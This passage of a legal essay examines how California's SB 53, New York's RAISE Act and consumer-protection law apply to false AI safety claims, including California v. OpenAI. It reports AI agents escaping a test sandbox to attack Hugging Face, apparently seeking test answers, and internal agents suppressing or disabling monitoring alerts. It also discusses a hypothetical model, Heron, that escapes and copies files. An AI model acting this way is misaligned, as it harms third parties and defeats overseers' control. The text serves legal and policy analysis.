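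The Act does not define "materially". A court might draw an analogy with investor and insurance law and ask whether the truth would have changed a reasonable reader's view of the danger. Heron fails to refuse 9% of these requests, four and a half times the 2% that Larch reported, which seems enough to change that view. The attorney general would not have to show that anyone relied on the figure or lost money because of it.

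The word "misleading" also covers half-truths, such as Larch's statement about the outside laboratory that tested a version with an extra filter. Larch's silence about Heron's escape in March is harder to punish because, as with investors' claims under Rule 10b-5, an omission violates the ban only if it makes a statement misleading.

### When a mistake is excusable

The ban exempts a developer's statement if it was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. If a Larch manager changed the refusal rate from 91% to 98%, the statement was not made in good faith. If the manager believed the figure but ignored two engineers' warnings that the scoring script was broken, the statement was probably unreasonable. If an engineer mistyped the number, the exemption would probably depend on whether Larch had a sensible procedure for checking figures before publication.

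Unlike investors suing for fraud, the attorney general therefore does not have to prove scienter. The standard is closer to negligence, which was also enough for the SEC's case against Presto. The standard should prevent a company from avoiding liability by keeping its spokespeople ignorant, since making a claim about a safety test without asking the people who ran it is hardly reasonable.

The exemption applies only to statements. The text contains no such defense for a large developer that fails to follow its framework, publish a required document or report an incident, even if the failure was an honest mistake. This is a significant change from ordinary fraud law, which seldom punishes a broken promise. If Larch is a large frontier developer and its framework promises new tests before each release, it violates SB 53 by releasing Heron 2 without those tests.

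### Developers without a penalty

The Act sets penalties for only some of the developers that the ban covers. A large frontier developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. If Larch trained Heron above the computing threshold but had revenue of only $400 million last year, it would break the law by lying about catastrophic risk, but it would face no penalty under the Act.

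Such a company could easily exist, because a startup can raise billions of dollars and train a frontier model before it has many customers. The attorney general might still be able to use California's general law against unfair business practices, because the Act leaves other legal remedies in place. Trade groups including the California Chamber of Commerce had objected to the revenue threshold, arguing that small companies can build risky models too and citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

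The gap appeared as legislators narrowed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter predecessor, SB 1047, in 2024. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection written two days before the 2025 session ended, lists what the final amendments changed.

| Subject | Earlier version of SB 53 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
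| False statements made reasonably and in good faith | No exemption | Exempt |
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Revenue of a "large" developer | Above $100 million | Above $500 million |
| Contractors who report wrongdoing | Protected | Not protected |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |

Most of these changes reduced either the penalty for a lie or the chance that anyone would discover it. The good-faith exemption is easier to defend, because without it a careful developer could face a penalty for an error it had no reasonable way to avoid.

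### What a million dollars can deter

Suppose a large developer expects a new model to earn $1 billion in profit over a year, or about $2.7 million a day, and plans to replace it on a fixed date. If the developer falsely claims to have finished a safety test, it can release the model two weeks early and gain about $38 million. Suppose also that the attorney general has a one-in-three chance of proving the lie, which is roughly the detection rate that Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated for corporate fraud. Nobody knows the rate for false statements about AI safety, and it could well be lower.

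With one violation, the expected penalty is about $333,000, or three hours' profit from the model. Even a developer certain to be caught would lose less than nine hours' profit. The earlier cap of $10 million would have raised the expected penalty to $3.3 million, or 29 hours' profit. The amendment cut the expected penalty by nine tenths, but even the original cap would not have prevented this lie.

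The result depends heavily on how a court counts violations, which the Act does not specify. The attorney general could argue that the developer committed four violations: a false statement about managing catastrophic risk, a false statement about complying with its framework, an inadequate transparency report and a failure to follow the framework. A more aggressive approach would count each day the developer failed to follow its framework as a separate violation.

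| How a court counts | Maximum penalty | Expected penalty | Equivalent profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One violation | $1 million | $0.33 million | 3 hours |
| Four violations | $4 million | $1.3 million | 12 hours |
| One violation for each of 90 days | $90 million | $30 million | 11 days |

The court would have to find about 115 violations and impose the maximum penalty for each to make the lie unprofitable. Counting each day as a separate violation would come close to that number, but the Act has no language about daily penalties. It also ties the penalty to the severity of the violation, so the maximum is not automatic.

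The developer might lose much more in other ways. Investors could use the attorney general's evidence in their own lawsuit. Customers might also leave, although the British study of financial firms suggests that a lie endangering only third parties may do little damage to a company's reputation.

Industry groups, by contrast, called a $1 million penalty excessive for a possible "paperwork error" and wanted developers to have at least 60 days to correct a violation. A correction period could be sensible for a late or incomplete form, but it would defeat the purpose of a ban on false statements, because a developer could lie, wait to see whether anyone noticed, and then correct the statement without paying a penalty.

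### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came a month after the law took effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was less cautious, calling it the first model that "hits" the high level, Fortune (2026) reported.

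The Midas Project, a watchdog group, soon alleged that OpenAI had released the model without misalignment safeguards that its own framework required. Misalignment here means behavior such as deceiving staff or sabotaging safety research. The group argued that the release violated SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their frameworks.

The dispute is about one row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For a model with High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and sets no further condition. According to a neighboring column on risks, such a model, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, could get around OpenAI's controls. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as those in a serious cyberattack, without human direction.

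OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that its wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy, and that it had no evidence Codex had long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

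The Midas Project has the better argument from the text, because the requirement itself contains no exception. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary from April 2025, also says the table "probably" requires misalignment safeguards at the High level. OpenAI has a reasonable argument from the requirement's purpose. If a model can escape control only when it has both abilities, it makes sense to require these safeguards only then.

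Even OpenAI's reading requires a judgment about whether Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI conceded that it had no robust test for this and had relied on substitutes and the judgment of internal experts. The Codex system card contains evidence on both sides. Codex made steady progress through long simulated attacks, and US government testers saw it produce new results after tens of hours of work. But it solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that the security company Irregular gave it.

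SB 53 would treat the possible violations differently. If OpenAI misread its own framework, it failed to comply with it, and good faith would not excuse that failure. The exemption covers statements, so it would protect OpenAI's public claim to have complied if the company's reading was honest and reasonable. Arguing that OpenAI hid the problem would be difficult, because the company admitted in the system card that its internal monitoring was not adequate for a full report on safeguards against misalignment.

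A court might also have to decide which OpenAI document SB 53 made binding. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* uses thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion, much like those in SB 53. If only the *Frontier Governance Framework* was binding in February, a breach of the *Preparedness Framework* might not have violated SB 53.

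The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing California's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. No public ruling appears to have settled what the framework required.

The argument resumed in July, after two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that the attack clearly showed long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*, Nolan (2026) reported that several experts also thought the models had reached the framework's "Critical" level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. But the definition of that level refers to finding unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and Johnston acknowledged that the flaws used in the attack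 might not have been severe enough. The attack also involved later and stronger models than Codex, so it does not prove that Codex had the same abilities in February.

### Whether the law rewards vague frameworks

A developer can lower its risk of violating SB 53 by promising less in its framework. The law lists ten subjects that a framework must address, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the use of outside evaluators, but sets no standard for any of them. Larch could promise to "conduct appropriate biological testing", or it could promise to send 500 dangerous requests to the release version and withhold that version if it answers more than 2% of them. Heron's true refusal rate is 91%, so it would fail the precise test, and Larch would violate the law by releasing it. If Larch had made only the vague promise, it could release Heron legally.

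Some frameworks may already be too loose to enforce. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) argues that OpenAI's document lets the company avoid the practices it describes. A developer can also rewrite an inconvenient promise. It has 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, so the public may learn of the change only after a release.

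The law rewards vague promises, because a developer with a vague framework commits itself to less, but vagueness does not excuse a false account of what the developer has already done. A large developer's transparency report must summarize its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. If Larch reported a refusal rate of 98%, the number would be false however loosely its framework described the test.

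The low penalty also limits developers' incentive to make vague promises. They risk at most $1 million for breaking a precise one, and precision may reassure their customers. Embarrassment and investor lawsuits are probably stronger reasons to be vague.

Legislators could reduce the problem without choosing the safety standards themselves by requiring each framework to name a test, the result that triggers action and the action that follows. They could also require developers to publish any clarification of a framework before the release it affects. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to explain its reading of the table before it released Codex, giving critics a chance to object first.

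### How the state would find out

SB 53 relies heavily on employees to report problems. A frontier developer may not retaliate against employees who report a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. This protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, for instance, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report.

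These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineers who warned about Larch's scoring script would probably qualify, but a salesperson who saw their emails would not. The salesperson could still rely on California's general whistleblower law to report a violation of the law, but would not have the Act's protection for reporting a danger when no law has been broken.

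The final amendments removed contractors from the Act's whistleblower protections. The Assembly committee pointed out that this excludes outside testers and auditors, such as the laboratory staff who know that Larch later removed a filter. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized these late changes. SB 53 also offers whistleblowers no reward, whereas an engineer who took a similar risk to expose Larch under the False Claims Act could receive hundreds of thousands of dollars.

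Developers must report only some safety incidents to the state. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death, bodily injury or catastrophic damage. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behavior. Heron injured nobody when it copied another company's files, so Larch probably had no duty to report the escape. Constantin (2026), citing Politico, notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the attack on Hugging Face did not trigger the Act's reporting rules either.

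Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services quarterly summaries of the risk from internal use of their models. The public cannot obtain these summaries, and only staff who need the information may see them. Secrecy may encourage companies to be more candid, and it keeps details of security weaknesses from attackers. But it also prevents journalists and researchers from comparing a company's private account with its public one. The office can make that comparison, although the Act gives it no express power to inspect logs or test a model.

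If the attorney general investigates, some evidence should be available. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, but they must keep the unredacted text for five years.

### Trust without much verification

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the Act provides no systematic way to verify compliance. The advocacy group expects enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Codex dispute fits this description, since a watchdog group found the problem by comparing two documents OpenAI had published.

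The case for the Act comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto and which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) defend that approach in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that AI changes so quickly that detailed rules could entrench bad policy, while waiting for certainty could leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards and makes them disclose evidence, which legislators can use to write better rules later. *Trust but Verify* says the approach also gives public bodies the power to verify companies' claims.

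The critics describe the present law more accurately. The legislature removed the audits that would have provided regular verification, so verification now depends mainly on somebody becoming suspicious. But the Carnegie report treats SB 53 as unfinished, and calls for a stronger network of evaluators and fuller reports of serious incidents. Its argument for starting with disclosure is also reasonable, because a developer's written claims give a future investigator something definite to check. Illinois has already gone further by requiring independent audits.

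### New York's version

Amendments weakened New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, bringing it close to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with legislators, and signed the final amendment in March 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment cut the maximum penalties by nine tenths. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

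An article in the National Law Review describes an earlier version of New York's false-statement rule, which applied only to documents that developers produced under the Act. It banned falsehoods and materially misleading statements or omissions, but only if the developer made them "knowingly". The final text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's wording. The rule is now broader because it covers careless statements as well as deliberate lies and is not limited to documents that the law requires. But it no longer mentions omissions, so a developer that leaves out a damaging fact may be safer unless the omission makes something else it wrote misleading.

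| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who pays penalties for false statements | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
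| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident happened |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for some employees | None in this Act |

New York's higher penalty for repeated violations makes little difference to the earlier example. If there is a one-in-three chance of proving the violation, a $3 million penalty costs the developer $1 million on average, or about nine hours' profit.

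The difference in regulators may matter more. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* notes that New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules under the RAISE Act and consider additional reporting requirements, while California's agencies can mostly only recommend that the legislature make changes. The department's RAISE Act office could use this power to ask for the test prompts and model versions behind a safety figure. Large developers must also pay the office's running costs, so its budget need not compete with other state spending. However, the Act has no whistleblower protection, so New York loses an important source of information, and developers' employees will have to rely on whatever other laws cover them.

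### OpenAI's proposed amendments

On August 21, 2026, a month after disclosing the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted the Act to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. Its definition of such an incident, which Constantin quotes, covers conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

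The definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, and it would cover Heron's escape if the files Heron copied were confidential. Monitoring would produce records that could later be used to show that a statement was false. But as reported, the proposals would not raise the penalty, extend it to smaller developers or give the state a way to check the records.

OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that the new duties could become a "moat" against smaller competitors, though he thought the protections might still be necessary. A year earlier, OpenAI had warned Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs more easily than startups. The legislature could limit this effect by using the revenue threshold to impose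 the monitoring duty only on large developers.

### Federal preemption

SB 53 does not apply where a valid federal law overrides (preempts) it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. California can also let developers meet its incident-reporting requirements by complying with a federal standard that is at least as strict.

Congress and the White House have both considered limiting state AI laws more broadly. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force would have to persuade a judge that the statute conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. California was still implementing SB 53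 when the Carnegie report came out on November 10, 2026, and Ziosi and colleagues hoped the state's experience would inform federal policy.

If Congress overrides the states, the statute's wording will determine which state laws survive. A statute that displaced only rules written for AI developers would end California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, but it could leave in place the state's general law against deceiving consumers. The attorney general has used that law to sue OpenAI over its public claims about safety.

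## Public safety claims as consumer deception: California v. OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, accusing the company of endangering the public and misleading people about how safely it tests its models. He relied mainly on the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which applies to businesses of every kind and is decades older than SB 53. The state can win a deception claim under the UCL without proving that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money. No court has ruled on the allegations yet.

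### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well some experimental models could hack, AI agents running on these models escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets and concluded that they were looking for the answers to the test. California alleges that about 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

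OpenAI has admitted much of this. It announced the attack on July 21 and published a technical report on August 26. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company saw models escaping their sandbox, or isolated test environment, in late May and let the evaluation continue. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs or failed to act on them.

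The state should therefore have little trouble proving that the attack happened. To prove deception, it must also show what OpenAI told the public and that those statements were likely to mislead people.

### What OpenAI said about its tests

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* begins by summarizing OpenAI's assurances. The table compares these assurances with the state's allegations and OpenAI's account.

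| Assurance, as the state describes it | What the state alleges | What OpenAI has acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI monitored its models robustly and watched experimental tests constantly | It ignored or missed signs of escape for weeks, and realized it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack | It saw escapes in late May, and earlier signals could have prevented the breach |
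| It tested models in sandboxes strong enough to stop them from breaking out | The test environment was "flawed and exploitable" | Models bypassed the controls that were supposed to keep them off the internet |
| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately left out or removed safeguards during experiments | It ran this evaluation without the filters that block high-risk hacking in its products |

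The left-hand column contains the state's paraphrases, and the case may depend on OpenAI's exact words. A general statement such as "We monitor our tests" could be true even if the monitoring worked badly, but a specific one such as "Our staff watch every test and can stop it within minutes" would be false if the agents ran for two and a half days without anyone noticing.

The date of a statement matters just as much. An assurance from 2024 may have been accurate for OpenAI's weaker models at the time. The same assurance would be much harder to defend if OpenAI repeated it in June 2026, after the escapes in late May. Leaving an old statement online could also mislead people who read it later, as with SolarWinds' security statement.

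OpenAI's first public account of the attack may become evidence. It said that the company's benchmarks "run in a highly isolated environment", where models could reach the network only to install software packages through an internal server. OpenAI can argue that this accurately describes the design, which the agents got around by finding previously unknown flaws. California can answer that an ordinary reader takes "highly isolated" to mean that the isolation works.

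The same account also credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity "internally". According to the state, OpenAI claims it learned of the loss of control only when Hugging Face reported the attack days later. Both could be true if the security team had noticed something odd without realizing that agents had left the sandbox. But a reader of the first account might well conclude that OpenAI's monitoring had caught the problem. Internal messages from those days should show who noticed what and when.

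California also alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework called for, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint. That framework was also at issue in the Codex dispute. If it clearly required such monitoring, the state could compare OpenAI's conduct with a written standard and would not need to argue about the meaning of "robust".

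OpenAI's later disclosures are more useful to its defense. In early October, it reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta cites this as evidence of danger, but it is harder to argue that a company is still deceiving the public about its monitoring once it has announced that the monitoring can fail.

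### More than 80 incidents, or 27

According to the state, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, Xinhua reports. If OpenAI presented those 27 as a complete list, it told a half-truth.

There may be an innocent explanation, because the title of OpenAI's public account, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, limits it to incidents that affected outsiders. An agent that escaped its sandbox but never left OpenAI's network would count as a loss of control but would not belong on that list. The state would then have to show that readers would still think the list covered every escape. A company can avoid this argument by publishing both totals and explaining the difference.

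Bonta's office announced its investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30. The office alleges that OpenAI refused to detail all the incidents it knew about. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company allegedly sent public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties.

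OpenAI says it has worked constructively with the attorney general's office and will continue to. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. The company told CNBC that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards.

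The reply about other labs does not answer the deception claim, because a developer that tells the public its sandboxes are secure is misleading people even if every developer's agents sometimes escape. The reports and notifications are more relevant because a judge can consider them when setting a penalty or deciding whether an order is necessary.

A company has the right to object to a subpoena, and some of OpenAI's redactions may have protected other companies' security. California's usual remedy for an inadequate response is to ask a court to order a better one. The European Commission, by contrast, can fine an AI developer for an incomplete answer to a formal request. Suing gave Bonta another way to get the information, since both sides in a lawsuit can demand documents and question witnesses under oath.

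### Why the state used consumer law

The UCL bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, as well as misleading advertising. Fraud ordinarily requires scienter, reliance and a loss, but under the UCL a statement is fraudulent if members of the public are "likely to be deceived". Courts judge this by how a reasonable member of the intended audience would understand the statement. The California Supreme Court has confirmed that even an accurate statement can violate the law if it is likely to mislead.

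Suppose Larch AI's website says "we test Heron in secure, isolated environments", and the writer believes it because nobody told them about Heron's escape in March. A court could still find that the sentence is likely to deceive. The state could win without proving what Larch's managers knew, although their knowledge would affect the size of the penalty. SB 53, by contrast, exempts statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

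The UCL also covers far more subjects than SB 53's own ban on false statements. OpenAI could argue that SB 53 does not cover many of its assurances about sandboxes because the attack on Hugging Face fell far short of a catastrophe, but that argument would not help it under the UCL.

The complaint's caption cites the UCL and a public nuisance statute but not SB 53, and neither Smalley nor Boone mentions an SB 53 claim. SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly, because a violation of almost any other law can count as an "unlawful" practice under the UCL. If OpenAI violated SB 53 by failing to follow its published framework, the attorney general could use that violation to prove a UCL claim.

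Private parties can also sue under the UCL, but since 2004 they, unlike the attorney general, have had to show that they lost money or property. Four days before Bonta sued, several nonprofits including Public Citizen filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organization can meet the requirement by diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission. The nonprofits will probably have to show that they diverted staff time in a similar way, and not just to prepare the lawsuit.

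### The penalties and orders the state wants

California seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. At that rate, one defendant would have to commit 400 violations to owe $1 million, which is SB 53's maximum for a single violation. But consumer cases can involve very many violations.

In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the California Supreme Court counted one violation for each customer who heard the sales pitch. The figures below are for a hypothetical case in which OpenAI published 20 misleading statements and 200,000 Californian customers read at least one of them.

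| How a court counts | Violations | Maximum penalty if both defendants are liable |
|---|---|---|
| One for each statement | 20 | $100,000 |
| One for each customer who read a statement | 200,000 | $1 billion |

The first total would be negligible for OpenAI, but the second would be a substantial expense. Violations are harder to count for a blog post than for a sales visit because the state may not know who read the post. Judges also consider how serious the misconduct was, how long it lasted, whether it was willful and how much the defendant can pay. They often impose less than the maximum. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

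The state also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly and surrender any profits from the alleged violations. Customers who paid for ChatGPT because of a false assurance might get some money back, but Hugging Face would not, because it paid OpenAI nothing. The profits would be hard to calculate because the state would have to work out how much OpenAI earned from the deception or from unsafe testing. As with ordinary contract damages, having to give up the gains would not by itself deter a lie unless the state was certain to prove it.

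A court order might change OpenAI's behavior more than a penalty would. California is asking the court to stop the alleged practices and require OpenAI to remove the alleged public nuisance. A judge could forbid the company from calling its tests isolated unless it has evidence that they are. Deliberately violating a UCL injunction can bring a penalty of up to $6,000 per violation, with each day the conduct continues counted as a separate violation, and can also be contempt of court.

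The nuisance claim does not require a false statement. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with rights the whole community shares, such as public health and safety. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers infrastructure, institutions and the public. If the judge rejects the deception claim because the assurances were too vague, the state could still win on nuisance and obtain an order about the tests. To do so, it would have to persuade the judge that the risk of future cyberattacks by escaped agents is an unreasonable interference. This is a much newer use of nuisance law than suing over pollution or a blocked road.

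### OpenAI's likely defenses

OpenAI will probably argue that some of its assurances were ordinary sales talk. A California appeals court considered this defense for satellite television advertisements in *Consumer Advocates v. EchoStar* (2003). It held that "crystal clear" video was too vague to support a claim, but that customers could sue over a promise of 50 channels. "Robust monitoring" is similarly vague, but "We monitor every training run" is closer to the promise of 50 channels because investigators can check it against the company's records.

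Courts may give safety assurances less leeway than praise of a television picture. Customers cannot check OpenAI's test environment for themselves as viewers can check a picture, so they have more reason to rely on the company's word. Context could also make a vague word more specific. If a company says its sandboxes are "secure" in a technical document about how it contains dangerous models, readers may reasonably expect that the models cannot easily get out.

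OpenAI could also argue that the adequacy of its safeguards is a matter of opinion on which experts disagree. California courts can treat an opinion as a statement of fact if the speaker claims special knowledge and listeners reasonably rely on it, as the state's Supreme Court explained in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992). OpenAI knows far more about its unreleased models than anyone outside the company. However, *Bily* involved a negligent misrepresentation claim against auditors, and a judge might be reluctant to apply the principle to predictions about a new technology.

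A harder question is whether OpenAI made the statements to sell anything. System cards, research papers and testimony to legislators are partly contributions to public debate, which the First Amendment protects more strongly than advertising. If a statement is not commercial speech, California may be unable to punish it under consumer law, even if it was careless and wrong.

The California Supreme Court faced this problem in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). Critics had accused Nike of using sweatshops, and the company defended its factories in press releases and in letters to newspapers and university officials. Marc Kasky, an activist, sued under the UCL, alleging that these statements were false. The court ruled four to three that they were commercial speech, because Nike was a business describing its own operations to actual and potential customers to protect its sales. The United States Supreme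 Court agreed to hear Nike's appeal but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the issue, and the parties then settled.

*Kasky* helps California considerably because Nike's statements were about how it made shoes, much as OpenAI's were about how it develops models. The ruling probably covers a blog post that reassures business customers about OpenAI's testing, but probably not a technical paper on sandbox design that only researchers are likely to read. System cards are in between, since customers consult them before buying but researchers and regulators also use them. Because *Kasky* was decided by a narrow vote and its appeal was never resolved, OpenAI has a reason to contest the issue in the higher courts.

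OpenAI may also argue that customers do not care how it tests models they cannot use. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), a manufacturer labeled locks "Made in U.S.A." although they involved foreign parts or labor. The locks worked, but the California Supreme Court let the buyers sue because people may reasonably pay more for a product made in a certain way. Some customers may likewise prefer a developer whose experiments do not endanger strangers. Others will care because an agent that can compromise OpenAI's internal systems might reach customers' data. OpenAI says that the July incident did not affect customer data.

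In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging among other things that they had falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. The Florida Attorney General relies on a state law against unfair and deceptive practices, and PPC Land reports that the ten counts include one of deceptive acts and one of fraudulent misrepresentation. The audience for the statements is less of a problem for Florida, because an assurance to users about the product they are using is plainly aimed at buyers. OpenAI can still argue that "safe" is vague, because no chatbot is safe for every person and purpose.

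### Claims with numbers: Workado and Pieces

Consumer law is easier to apply when a company gives a figure. Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. In April 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, alleged that independent testing had found the tool only 53% accurate on general-purpose text, where random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

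Workado had also told customers that it developed the tool using varied material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. According to the FTC, the model was trained or fine-tuned to work well only on academic writing. The company's accuracy figure might therefore have been reasonable for student essays, but some customers wanted to check marketing copy and websites.

Workado settled, and the order became final in August 2025. Under the order, Workado may claim that its detectors are effective only if the claim is not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. It must keep that evidence, notify customers about the settlement and report to the FTC on its compliance for several years. The order did not require Workado to pay anything.

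The requirement to hold evidence in advance is called substantiation. The FTC developed it in *Pfizer* (1972), a case about advertisements for a sunburn treatment. A company that makes an objective claim implies that it has a reasonable basis for it, so making the claim without one is deceptive. How much evidence the company needs depends on factors including the type of claim, the cost of testing and the harm a false claim could do. A company that says "tests show" something must have tests that show it.

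Under the substantiation rule, the government has to prove only that a company lacked adequate evidence for a claim when it made it. Suppose Larch never tested Heron but guessed that it refused 98% of dangerous requests. An investor or insurer would need to show that the guess was wrong. The FTC could instead ask for the evidence behind the guess, and Larch would have violated the rule even if a later test confirmed the figure. Because Heron's refusals concern biological weapons, the FTC could also demand stronger evidence than it would for a claim about how fast the model writes.

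California applies a weaker version of this rule. State law lets the attorney general demand the evidence behind factual claims in consumer advertising. Private plaintiffs cannot do this and must prove that the claim was false or misleading, as a state appeals court held in *National Council Against Health Fraud v. King Bio* (2003). This difference is likely to decide many cases about safety figures that only the developer can reproduce.

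Texas brought a similar case about medical AI. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold a system that summarizes patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were providing it with patient data. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, or fewer than one in 100,000. A hallucination is something false the AI made up.

Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces in September 2024. His office had concluded that the company's error-rate figures were "likely inaccurate", but it did not publish its own error rate, so outsiders cannot compare the claimed rate with a measured one, as they can for Workado. Pieces paid no penalty, denied wrongdoing and maintained that it had reported its rate accurately.

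Confirming a rate this low requires a lot of checking. If reviewers find no severe errors in n randomly chosen summaries, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. To support a claim of fewer than one in 100,000, they would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. If a nurse took three minutes to compare each summary with the patient's record, this would take 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work. An automated checker would be faster, but someone would have to establish how often it misses errors.

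The rate also depends on which errors the company counts as "severe." A company could count an invented drug allergy but not an invented date, or exclude any error that a doctor later corrected. For five years, the settlement requires Pieces to define the measures it advertises and explain how it calculated them, or hire an independent auditor to support them. A hospital that has the definition can judge whether the rate covers the errors it worries about. Pieces must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable harmful uses of its products.

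Workado's claim was easy to test because anyone could give the product new texts and count the mistakes. OpenAI's alleged assurances are mostly about sandboxes and monitoring, so California will have to rely much more on internal documents and witnesses than the FTC did with Workado.

### The FTC's investigation and its limits

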